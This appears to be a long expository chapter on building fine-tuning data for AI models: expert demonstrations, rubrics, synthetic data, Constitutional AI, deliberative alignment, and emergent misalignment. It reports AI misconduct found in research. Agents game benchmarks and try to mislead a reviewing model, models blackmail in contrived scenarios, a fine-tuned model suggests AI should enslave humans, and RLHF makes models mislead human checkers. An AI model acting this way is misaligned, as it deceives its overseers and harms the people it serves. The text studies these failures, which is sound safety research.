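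Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested the first part of Schulman's argument in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They asked Google's PaLM 2-M short factual questions, such as where a place is located, and repeated each one many times with different worked examples in the prompt. They sorted the questions by how reliably the model answered them, then fine-tuned it on different kinds of question, always with the correct answer, and tested it on new questions. The table compares two of the training sets, one with questions the model had sometimes answered correctly before fine-tuning and one with questions it had never answered correctly.

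| Facts in the training set | Accuracy at the best stopping point | Accuracy after learning the whole set |
|---|---|---|
| Sometimes recalled before training | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Never recalled before training | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than known ones, so early in training it had learned few of them and they did little harm. Once it had learned them all, it gave wrong answers to many questions it could easily answer before. In mixed training sets, the damage grew roughly in proportion to the number of unknown facts the model had learned. Stopping training early avoided most of the damage. Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" did too, but the model then declined to answer many of the test questions.

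The test used short questions and one base model, and its training sets contained far more unknown facts than ordinary demonstrations would. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found a similar effect in longer answers. The researchers had a model write short biographies, both from memory and with retrieved documents. The biographies written with documents were more accurate, but fine-tuning on them made the model's later biographies less accurate than fine-tuning on those written from memory. *How Do Language Models Learn Facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) used small models and invented people, and found that fine-tuning on new individuals quickly damaged what the models remembered about the people they had already learned about.

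Fine-tuning can still add facts, as Raghavendra and colleagues showed with 100 news events. A developer adding facts may be better off using documents than chats, as Anthropic did to teach models about its constitution. For demonstrations, the most direct remedy is to ask the model first to see what it knows, as Reflection did for Beam. This suits questions with short answers, because software can easily compare the model's attempts with a known answer. But a two-page explanation of a tax rule may contain 40 claims, and someone would have to check each one against what the model knows.

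RL has a mixed record here too. *How RLHF Preference Model Tuning Works* (2023) notes that InstructGPT's preference training made some hallucination worse. On tasks such as summarising a given text, where every fact should come from the prompt, OpenAI reported made-up information in 41% of GPT-3's answers, 8% of the SFT model's and 17% of the finished model's. This shows that RL reduces false statements only if the scorer notices them, and contractors comparing fluent summaries can miss an invented detail. The result doesn't contradict Schulman's point about missing knowledge, because the prompts in this test supplied the facts.

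### When the model is as good as the writer

The loss is lowest when the model responds exactly as its demonstrators do, so imitation doesn't directly train it to do better than they would. Lecture slides on behaviour cloning from EPFL, a Swiss university, summarise this as "The student can't do better than teacher." *Llama 2* similarly describes a fine-tuned model's performance as capped by the writing ability of the most skilled annotators. If the model is already better than the writer at some task, training on the writer's answers can make it worse.

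This is no longer rare. METR reported in November 2026 that models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. For such work, a model can learn little from a typical expert's solution, and the developer would need to find one of the few people who are still better.

People still do better than models at other kinds of work, including many freelance projects. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reports a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, so the professionals did better on most of the projects. The best agent had scored only 2.5% when the index appeared in October 2025. Professionals' demonstrations of these projects could therefore still teach models something, though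 that may soon change.

The ceiling is less strict than the slides suggest, because a model learns from many people. If 40% of writers get a question right and the rest all make different mistakes, the right answer is still the most common one, and a model running at a low temperature will usually choose it. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found this effect in chess, where a model trained only on games by players rated up to 1,000 played at a level of about 1,500 when the temperature was low. Averaging across writers fails if they share a misconception, and it can't produce an idea that none of them had.

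### Weak supervisors and strong models

If a strong model has already acquired an ability in pretraining, a less capable teacher might only need to show it which ability to use. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). People cannot yet supervise models that are far more capable than themselves in every field, so the researchers used a small model in the role of the human teacher:

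1. They trained the small model on correct answers to a task.
2. The small model labelled new questions and made some mistakes.
3. They fine-tuned a large model on those labels, mistakes included.
4. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers.

They measured success by how much of the gap between the small model and the large model's best performance the training had closed:

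$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{large model trained on correct answers} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 75% and the large model trained on correct answers 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied its teacher perfectly would also score 60% and recover none of it.

GPT-4 usually did better than its weak teachers, which is evidence against a strict skill ceiling. On language tasks, the researchers also added a loss term that favours the student's own confident predictions over the teacher's labels. With this term and a teacher at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 recovered nearly 80% of the gap. Results were much worse at predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, the tested task closest to judging an assistant's behaviour. Ordinary fine-tuning rarely recovered more than 20%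 of the gap on that task.

These results date from December 2023 and involve labels and short answers, so they provide little evidence about demonstrations of work that takes days. Burns and colleagues also warn that future models may imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's, because their pretraining data contains so much human writing. A model that has learned to predict what a mistaken expert would write can reduce its loss by reproducing the expert's mistakes.

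Experts could also demonstrate only the tasks they can do well and rely on the model to generalise to harder ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Their questions ranged from primary school to university science, and all had known answers. The finding may not hold for dilemmas about values, because an easy case may leave out the conflict that makes a hard case difficult.

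### From answers to rubrics

Even if human answers are losing their value, spending on experts is rising fast, partly because people still do many jobs better than models and know things that no public text contains. Foody distinguishes knowing how to do a task from knowing how a particular company does it, with its own systems and policies, and argues that no model has either kind of knowledge by default.

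But developers also pay experts to create tests for work that has no automatic one, such as a financial analysis or an advertisement. Dzieza reports that AI companies have spent billions of dollars on this. The tests are usually rubrics, which are written lists of criteria that a person or another model uses to grade a response. For a letter to a landlord, a lawyer's rubric might award three points for stating the correct deadline and two for asking for written confirmation, and deduct four for citing a law that does not exist.

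Other experts build the tasks. Some write requests that a model fails, which workers call "stumpers". In projects that Mercor calls "world-building", lawyers, consultants or bankers play the staff of an imaginary company and produce a hundred or more documents, for example about a mining firm considering a move into data centres. A second team uses the documents to devise tasks that a model gets wrong. Mercor also bought Deeptune, a start-up that had spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for agents to practise in.

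Much of the remaining work is reviewing. The financial advisers in Mercor's listing were to check how a model builds a portfolio, assesses risk and plans retirement withdrawals. According to the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*, AI companies are in effect looking for people to do editorial work, such as judging whether a text is clear and accurate.

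Workers still write ideal answers for models. One worker Dzieza interviewed began on a project where several hundred people wrote questions, then ideal answers, and then a detailed list of what made each answer ideal. Others write such answers, known as "golden outputs", from an existing rubric, or explain each step towards one in the style of a model's reasoning. Mercor's revenue figures do not separate these tasks from rubrics, reviews and simulated workplaces, so it is unclear how much of the growing spending still goes to demonstrations.

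A rubric is more economical than an answer. If a lawyer charging \$400 an hour takes three hours to write either one, it costs \$1,200. The answer gives the model one response to imitate, while the rubric can be used to grade 1,000 of the model's own attempts, at \$1.20 of human labour each. These attempts need not resemble one another, and they reflect what the model has already learned and the mistakes it actually makes.

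Judging can also require less skill than writing. *Llama 2* compares it to art, which people can criticise without being artists. Brown, in *Large Language Models and RL from Human Feedback*, presents comparisons as an answer to the question "What if I can't demonstrate something?" For example, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip. Few people could have worked out the joint movements, but a person only had to choose the better clip from each of about 900 pairs, which took less than an hour.

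Some behaviour, such as a backflip, is easy to recognise, but a mistake in a long program or a tax opinion may be as hard to find as it was to avoid. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models with RL on difficult reading and programming questions and gave people between three and ten minutes to check each answer. The training made the answers more convincing but no more accurate, and the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24 percentage points for reading and 18 for programming. They might have caught more errors with more time or a good rubric, but writing a good rubric requires knowing the subject well, and checking a day's work by an agent takes far longer than ten minutes.

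## Letting models write the answers

Having models write the examples avoids much of this expense. A model can produce a short example for about a cent, keep to one style, and write a new set whenever the developer changes its rules. People still contribute, usually by supplying sample tasks, principles or a policy. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the change from instruction datasets written entirely by people to largely synthetic ones.

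### Expanding a few tasks into many

In December 2022, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Instruct*, turned 175 tasks into more than 52,000. The researchers and their labmates wrote the first 175, each with an instruction and one worked case. The base version of GPT-3 did most of the rest:

1. Software drew eight instructions from the pool, usually six human-written and two model-written, and GPT-3 added new ones to the list.
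2. GPT-3 decided whether each new instruction called for classification, such as saying whether a sentence contains a grammatical error.
3. For most tasks, GPT-3 wrote an input and then the output. For classification, it chose the label first and wrote an input to fit, because otherwise it tended to write only grammatical sentences.
4. Software discarded instructions that closely resembled an existing one, mentioned images or graphs, or were too long or too short. The others joined the pool, and the process began again.

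The finished set had 52,445 instructions and 82,439 worked examples, with outputs averaging 19 words. In one example, a pet writes to its owner to complain that the owner has become less affectionate. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the outputs were correct.

Fine-tuning on this set still raised GPT-3's score for overlap with the reference answers from 6.8 to 39.9 on 119 unfamiliar tasks. An early InstructGPT model, which OpenAI had trained on human demonstrations, scored 40.8. Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 had mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop when it should. Training on wrong answers in the right format can correct that, so the higher score is stronger evidence of better form than of better accuracy.

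The method spread quickly. Alpaca, from 2023, used it to write new instructions but took the answers from a stronger OpenAI model, as *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) explains. According to *ANDES* (2026), the early methods often lacked variety because they generated all their tasks from the same seed tasks. A later method, Magpie, needs no seed tasks. It gives a finished chat model only the text that normally precedes a user's message, and the model writes a plausible request. Some recent methods also adjust the data as the model being trained improves.

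### Criticism and revision

Self-Instruct gives a developer little control over how the assistant behaves. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, added that control by writing 16 short principles about avoiding harm. They started from a model that Anthropic had trained to be helpful but not harmless. In one example, a user asks it for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi:

1. The model agrees and recommends an app named VeryEasyHack, which does not exist.
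2. An instruction based on one of the principles tells the model to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in its answer. It writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. Another instruction tells it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. The new version advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble.
4. The original question and the revised answer become a demonstration, without the criticism or the principle.

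The researchers ran the second and third steps four times for each prompt, choosing a principle at random each time, and trained on the revisions from all four rounds. Many later methods also filter the answers. In this example, a filter would discard any revision that still recommends the app and keep the one that advises against hacking. It should also discard refusals to harmless questions such as "How do I see who is using my own wifi?"

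Crowdworkers had written 42,496 prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, and a model wrote another 140,335. Four revisions per prompt gave about 731,000 revised answers. To keep the model helpful, the researchers also included in the training data its ordinary answers to 135,296 human-written prompts. People did not judge harmfulness, but they wrote many of the prompts and had trained the starting model to be helpful.

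A scoring model trained on human judgements rated the answers less harmful but also less helpful after each revision. The first revision usually removed most of the harmful content. The criticisms were often inaccurate or exaggerated, and for large models, skipping them made almost no difference to the scores. The instruction to rewrite therefore seems to have mattered more than the criticisms.

Crowdworkers judged the model from this supervised stage less harmful than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than one trained with RL on human judgements of harm. It became less harmful than both only after its own round of RL, in which a model compared answers using the principles. With too much of this RL, models began adding phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile prompts.

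Anthropic still uses written principles to produce training data. According to *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026), it uses the January 2026 version of Claude's constitution to create synthetic data and rank responses during training. The conversations about dilemmas that reduced Claude's misconduct also depended on a final rewrite to align them with the constitution.

### Answering with the rules in view

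After the supervised stage of Constitutional AI, a model has seen only the improved answers and has to infer the principles from them. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a way to teach the rules themselves, which the company used for its o-series reasoning models:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. For each safety prompt, put the relevant part of the safety specification in the system prompt and have the model write its reasoning and an answer.
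3. Have a grading model that also sees the specification filter out poor results.
4. Remove the specification from the prompts and run SFT on the reasoning and answers that remain.
5. Continue with RL, using the same grading model to supply rewards.

If $x$ is the user's prompt, $s$ the specification and $y$ the reasoning and answer, then the second and fourth steps are

$$y \sim p(\cdot \mid s, x), \qquad L(\theta) = -\ln p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

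The model writes $y$ with the specification in its context but then learns to produce $y$ from the prompt alone. Since the reasoning refers to the rules, the model can lower its loss by learning to recall them. The developer therefore does not have to include a long policy in every conversation.

OpenAI gives an example in which a user writes in a simple letter-substitution code and tells the model not to print the decoded message. The user wants an untraceable way to take payments for a pornographic website, so that the police can't find the owner. o1 decodes the message in its reasoning, compares it with the policy on helping people break the law, and refuses. A model that had only learned to refuse familiar-looking requests might have missed this one.

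OpenAI reports that o1 was better than GPT-4o at resisting jailbreaks and at answering harmless questions. However, o1, unlike GPT-4o, could reason at length before answering, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of teaching the specification.

Later tests on open models were less encouraging. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) had seven reasoning models write training examples for six smaller chat models. The larger teachers gave safer answers themselves, but their students were not reliably safer. A 14-billion-parameter student also lost about half its score on mathematics and general knowledge after learning from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

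The student models learned to reason about safety but sometimes still gave a harmful answer at the end. When the researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt, many prompts that had first produced a harmful answer produced safe answers more than half the time. The harmful answers were also closer to what the students would have written before this training. The students had apparently learned a new way of responding without fully losing the old one.

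### Human questions and model answers

Ma, Mizuki and colleagues (2025), in *Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models*, tested whether people still need to write the questions when models write the answers. They took about 454,000 opening messages that people had sent to chatbots and had open models write new answers. They then compared the resulting datasets with Magpie's, in which models had written the questions too. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations in which GPT-4 scores the model's answers from 1 to 10.

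| Training examples | Human-written questions | Model-written questions | Model that wrote the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49,052 | 6.20 | 5.61 | Llama 3.1 405B for both |
| 200,000 | 6.50 | 5.82 | Gemma 2 27B for both |
| 300,000 | 6.54 | 6.40 | Llama 3.1 405B for human questions, 70B for model questions |

The first two rows are the best evidence that human questions work better, because the same model wrote both sets of answers. In the third, a stronger model answered the human questions, yet the gap was the smallest. One base model, OLMo 2 13B, scored higher with Magpie (6.85 against 6.49), possibly because that version of Magpie included longer conversations. Human questions probably work better generally because people ask for things that a model would not generate as questions.

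The answers mattered even more. Llama scored 4.15 when trained on the chatbots' original answers from 2023, even when a model had picked the best answer to each question. It scored 6.82 when trained on new answers to the full set of questions. Ma and colleagues removed conversations flagged as toxic, so the experiment did not test which questions best teach a model when to refuse.

*I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024) compared training on human answers with training on model answers to the same questions. After fine-tuning on 1,000 algebra problems, an instruction-tuned Mistral 7B solved 20.6% of new problems if it had learned from human solutions and 30.2% if it had learned from GPT-4's. Training on the human solutions also reduced its accuracy on school word problems from 41.3% to 26.4%, while training on GPT-4's raised it to 55.3%.

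GPT-4's solutions were longer, but length does not explain the difference. When GPT-4 expanded the human solutions step by step, the results were longer than its own solutions, yet the model trained on them solved only 22.3% of the algebra problems. Ren and colleagues think familiarity is part of the reason, because even before training, the models gave higher probabilities to model-written text than to human text. Training on familiar answers changes the model's style less, so it may also disturb its other abilities less. The tests covered mathematics, code and common-sense questions, where right answers are easy to identify. They do not show that a model would write better answers about contested values.

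Human judgement may also be worth its higher price at some budgets. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) spent equal amounts on human and synthetic preference data. They used the preferred answers for SFT and then the full pairs for preference training. For helpfulness, they estimated that a human-labelled pair cost \$1.30 and a synthetic one about one cent, so \$1,000 bought 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic ones.

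Models trained on synthetic data improved quickly over the first few hundred dollars of spending and then levelled off, probably because one small model had written every example. On helpfulness, the best human data overtook the synthetic data for two of three base models, but only at \$13,000. On summarisation, human data never caught up. Splitting the budget between human and synthetic data did not help. Human data also varied greatly in quality. One human dataset, which inferred preferences from Reddit votes, made models worse than before training, perhaps because Reddit users also upvote jokes.

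*HREF* (2024) found that every model it tested as a judge strongly preferred model-written answers to human ones. The same judges agreed with people more often when they could consult a human-written answer. The judges' preference makes the helpfulness results less certain, because a model judged them, but it doesn't affect the algebra results, which software checked.

### A current mixture

The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes how Reflection combined these methods in 2026. The table gives the SFT data for the alignment version of Beam.

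| Demonstrations | Share of examples | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with the agentic version, such as coding and science | 57.96% | 56.18% |
| Working with users and tools | 17.33% | 9.99% |
| Conversations with several turns | 15.10% | 24.53% |
| Questions about long documents | 3.78% | 8.56% |
| Following instructions across several turns | 2.83% | 0.51% |
| Safety | 1.62% | 0.18% |
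| Answering only when the model knows | 0.91% | 0.03% |
| Identity | 0.48% | 0.01% |

The last three rows make up 3% of the examples but only 0.22% of the tokens. Reflection made a small, targeted set of examples for each principle it trained with RL, so that RL would have something to reinforce.

The conversations began with messages that people had sent to chatbots. A model playing the user then continued them for up to 32 turns. Reflection removed replies in which the assistant guessed at live information instead of admitting it had no access. It also used at most three prompts from each group of similar ones, since users often send messages based on the same template.

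For the safety set, Reflection repeatedly trained a model, looked for prompts that made it comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones, and added those prompts to the data. The answers came from a version of deliberative alignment, in which a model given the safety policy wrote several candidates and a judge discarded the bad ones. A second model then rewrote the reasoning so that it weighed safety principles instead of reciting the policy. Only the last reply in each conversation counted in the loss, so earlier replies could be harmful and the model would learn to recover from them.

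Reflection often used earlier versions of Beam to write the example answers. The version that wrote the "I don't know" examples had already gone through RL that rewarded admitting ignorance. Successive revisions to the SFT data, including one based on Beam's own answers, raised the model's estimated win rate against a competitor from about 24% to 37% before RL began.

In Reflection's tests, the finished Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests. It answered only 81.5% of harmless ones, even though the developers had looked for over-refusals in every round. RL had made over-refusal worse, and merging Beam's two versions later only partly reversed this.

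### AI agents that design the training

In all these methods, people still decide how to produce the data. Chen, Wen and Kirchner left that decision to AI agents in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026). Each team of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one of ten problems in a small open model, including deception, privacy violations and giving in to jailbreaks. An agent read earlier research, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and then saw its scores on three to five benchmarks. The agent could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. In 74% of the agents' methods, the small model trained partly on its own writing.

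The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. If a model rose from 60% to 80% on a benchmark, it had closed half of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if it made no improvement on just one of them. They also rejected methods that clearly harmed mathematics, general knowledge or instruction following. For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen.

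For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience proposed 30 ideas for seven of the problems, spending up to eight hours on each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which probably scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct comparison. In a separate test, giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

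In another experiment, which was closer to curating demonstrations, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 solely by creating training data. It tried more than 50 datasets in about 60 hours. The best had around 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public data, and brought the model to an alignment score of 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. But the early version had already learned from some alignment data, and Sonnet had been optimising for the same automated audit that produced these scores.

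The researchers found cheating in 39 of the agents' 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. In others, it built training data that imitated a benchmark or tried to mislead the model reviewing its proposal. None of the methods that the study reports as its best came from these attempts.

The approach also needs a problem that people can already measure. When agents optimised for a single benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, so people have to find several good tests of the same problem. The researchers did not check whether the improvements would persist after long RL training on other tasks.

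### Choosing rules and finding shared mistakes

Using models to write the data makes large datasets much cheaper. The 120,000 expert answers in the earlier coverage example would cost \$144 million. At Banerjee and colleagues' rate of about a cent per example, a model could write as many for around \$1,200. That rate is for short conversations written by a small model, and long agentic tasks would cost far more. Even so, a developer that changes its policy can afford to have a model rewrite every answer. But the data will cover only the kinds of variation that a person or another model has specified.

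The choice of principles also matters more when revision takes little effort, because one sentence in them can affect hundreds of thousands of answers. Bai and colleagues say they chose their 16 principles ad hoc for research, and that a wider group of people should develop such principles in future.

Errors that the writer and the grader share are harder to catch. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and a grader catches 80% of the errors without rejecting any correct answers. Of the 920 answers left, 20 are wrong, or about 2%. Now suppose half the errors come from a misconception that the grader shares. The grader misses all 50 of those and catches 40 of the others, leaving 60 wrong answers among 960, or about 6%. If the model in the wifi example had wrongly learned that using any unprotected network was legal, it could repeat the claim in its criticism and revision,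 and a grader with the same misconception would approve it.

Real graders make such mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that model judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. The effect was stronger for models from the same company or family as the judge. Using a different or better grader may not solve the problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and specialised grading models tended to go wrong on the same items. A model can also pick up other traits from the model that wrote its examples, and checking individual answers may not reveal them.

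Reflection used people to look for errors of this kind. Every two weeks, it collected new human ratings of Beam's latest answers to 200 to 300 prompts, with five people comparing each pair. It used these ratings to correct its automatic judges. At first, the raters mostly rewarded answers that covered every part of a request, but as Beam improved, they cared more about whether an answer stayed focused. A judge based only on the early ratings would have kept favouring thoroughness.

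## Side effects of training on examples, and whether the behaviour lasts

Even when every answer passes review, a set of demonstrations can give a model unwanted habits or make it worse at tasks the examples don't cover. Developers rarely stop training after SFT, so the intended behaviour also has to last through later training.

### Habits that survive filtering

The obvious way to keep a bad habit out of a model is to delete the demonstrations that show it. In June 2026, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind reported that such filtering often works surprisingly poorly. They studied three habits that Gemini 3 Flash had after SFT:

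- Date confusion, in which the model doubts that the year is really 2026. The researchers tested for it with 800 requests to summarise documents dated 2026.
- Blackmail, in a contrived scenario like the one in which Claude Opus 4 threatened an engineer.
- Negative emotion, which the model expresses when a user repeatedly tells it that it is wrong.

To find the source of these habits, the researchers used the same training prompts with different sets of answers. They took 10,000 random prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, whose own SFT version had none of the three habits. One set of answers came from Olmo's dataset, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote another set. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate copy of the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on each set.

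Date confusion and blackmail persisted after training on Gemini's answers but not after training on the other models' answers. The base model and the prompts were the same each time, so the answers must have caused the difference. Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the researchers switched to Olmo's prompts, almost regardless of which model had answered them.

To find out which answers mattered, the researchers then used an automatic rater to pick out 734 prompts for which Gemini's answer or the Olmo dataset's answer mentioned a date, and 540 for which either answer involved role-play. They tested the date prompts for their effect on date confusion and the role-play prompts for their effect on blackmail. The results had the same pattern in both cases.

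| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Habit after training |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo dataset's answers | Present |
| Olmo dataset's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Present |
| Deleted | Olmo dataset's answers | Absent |

Swapping the answers to about 7% of the prompts removed date confusion, and swapping about 5% removed blackmail. Deleting the same prompts had almost no effect. A swap replaces a bad example with a good one. After a deletion, nothing in the dataset shows how to treat a date in 2026, and more than 9,000 other Gemini answers still influence the model. A developer who finds a bad demonstration may do better to rewrite it than to delete it.

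### Why deleting examples may fail

One explanation the researchers considered is that filters miss mild versions of a habit. For instance, Gemini might call a report from 2026 "hypothetical" in passing, and a model trained on enough such remarks might begin to dispute the date openly.

Another is subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output is unrelated to the trait. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examines a case in which a Qwen model began expressing a love of cats after training on number sequences. Subliminal learning occurs between models that started from the same parameters. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash started from different parameters, so it is an unlikely explanation here.

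A model might also infer from its training data what kind of assistant would have written all the answers, and then adopt the rest of that assistant's character. If so, deleting the date prompts would leave thousands of other clues to that character. But the results for negative emotion do not fit the simplest version of this idea, in which the model recognises the writer as Gemini and adopts all of Gemini's habits together.

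Training on the Olmo answers removed two of the three habits, which is evidence against two ways those habits could have come from pretraining. If pretraining had fixed them permanently, no set of answers could have removed them. If the prompts had left the right behaviour open, so that the model fell back on what it learned in pretraining, changing only the answers should have made little difference. The second explanation could still account for the third habit, negative emotion.

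The main remaining explanations for date confusion and blackmail are mild examples and an inferred character. When the researchers mixed the two sets of answers at random, date confusion rose smoothly with the share written by Gemini, as it would if many small clues added up. They treat this as mild evidence for an inferred character. Blackmail needed fewer Gemini answers, and became more frequent even when Gemini had answered just 89 of the 10,000 prompts. Those 89 all came from a safety dataset and involved a refusal by one of the models. The researchers suspect that Gemini blackmails because it tends to play along with fictional scenarios, a tendency that many kinds of answer could pass on.

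These results are preliminary. In the blackmail comparison, Olmo hardly ever identified an opportunity to blackmail anyone, so the absence of blackmail may only show that it was less capable. The Gemini model trained on Olmo's answers did identify the opportunity, though slightly less often than the others, and it was the least likely to take it.

### Narrow bad examples with broad effects

The clearest case of a model learning more than its examples show is emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model behave badly in unrelated situations. Jan Betley and colleagues at the nonprofit Truthful AI discovered it by accident and described it in February 2025. They had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, such as a function that copies a file, and every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw.

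The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the journal version of the study. It also gave misaligned answers to a selection of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o. When asked for philosophical thoughts, it suggested that AI should enslave humans. The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on which questions are asked, and Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) gives 5.9% for a larger set. The model still declined to give a recipe for napalm, so it had not simply stopped refusing harmful requests.

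Betley's team also produced the effect without code, by training on numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Quanta Magazine reports that other researchers trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous tips for extreme sports, and that these models gave malicious answers 40% of the time. RL can cause the effect too. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's o3-mini became misaligned on other subjects after it was rewarded for inaccurate advice. A reward is just a number, with no malicious text to copy, so the researchers suspect that the training drew on something already in the model.

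The user's request also matters. Betley's team trained other models on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that users wanted it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Those models did not become broadly misaligned in the original tests, so the insecure code alone was not enough to cause the effect. The models seemed to respond to what the code implied about whoever had written it.

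### A malicious character, or similarity to the training data

Wang and colleagues looked for that implied writer inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts. They checked which features had become more active after training on bad advice. The most important one responded strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

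In their view, a model learns many characters in pretraining, some of them malicious. Fine-tuning strengthens a malicious character because it makes the bad answers more probable and so lowers the loss. A simplified calculation shows how narrow examples could have this effect. Suppose the model chooses between two characters, and let $D$ be a set of demonstrations with prompts $x_i$ and answers $y_i$. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the character is malicious become

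$$\frac{P(\text{malicious} \mid D)}{P(\text{helpful} \mid D)} = \frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{helpful})} \prod_i \frac{P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{malicious})}{P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{helpful})}$$

Suppose the odds of the malicious character against the helpful one start at 1 to 99, and the malicious character slips a flaw into half of its code while the helpful one does so 1% of the time. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds by 50, so the probability of the malicious character rises from 1% to 34% after one example and 96% after two. If the user has asked for flawed code to show a class, both characters would write it, so the odds hardly change. Fine-tuning adjusts parameters gradually and does not carry out this calculation, but the result matches the experiment with the security course.

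Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) offer some evidence of where such characters come from. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, they studied similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits Anthropic's suspicion that its models had learned from science fiction how an AI behaves in a crisis.

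Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the idea that the model takes on an evil character. They argue that bad behaviour spreads to prompts that resemble the training data, as any learned behaviour might. To measure resemblance, they recorded the internal activity $h(x)$ that a prompt $x$ produced in the model before the harmful training, and compared it with the average $\bar{h}$ over the training prompts:

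$$d(x) = 1 - \cos(h(x), \bar{h})$$

The distance $d$ is zero when the two point in the same direction. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, prompts at a smaller distance led to more malicious answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73. When the researchers instead prompted a model to be evil, distance made no difference. The correlation overstates how well distance predicts any one answer, because the researchers averaged over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer that gave the best result.

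They also changed the format of the training data while keeping its content. In one dataset, a user asks what music the assistant likes, and it says it is fond of out-of-tune recorder solos. In the reformatted version, the user asks for a function that returns the assistant's favourite music, and the function returns the same sentence. Switching from chat to code or from code to chat cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. If the content alone had made the model adopt a malicious character, the format should have mattered much less.

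The two accounts are partly compatible, because a model could learn to play a malicious character only in certain contexts. Whatever the mechanism, changing how the model learns may not prevent the broader misbehaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried several learning schedules in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* and found none that taught the narrow task equally well while leaving the model better behaved elsewhere.

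### Good examples can hide the problem

Few developers would train a model only on insecure code. In a real dataset, careless or malicious answers are usually mixed with many good ones, which might cancel their effect. In tests by Wang and colleagues, misalignment appeared only when at least 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad.

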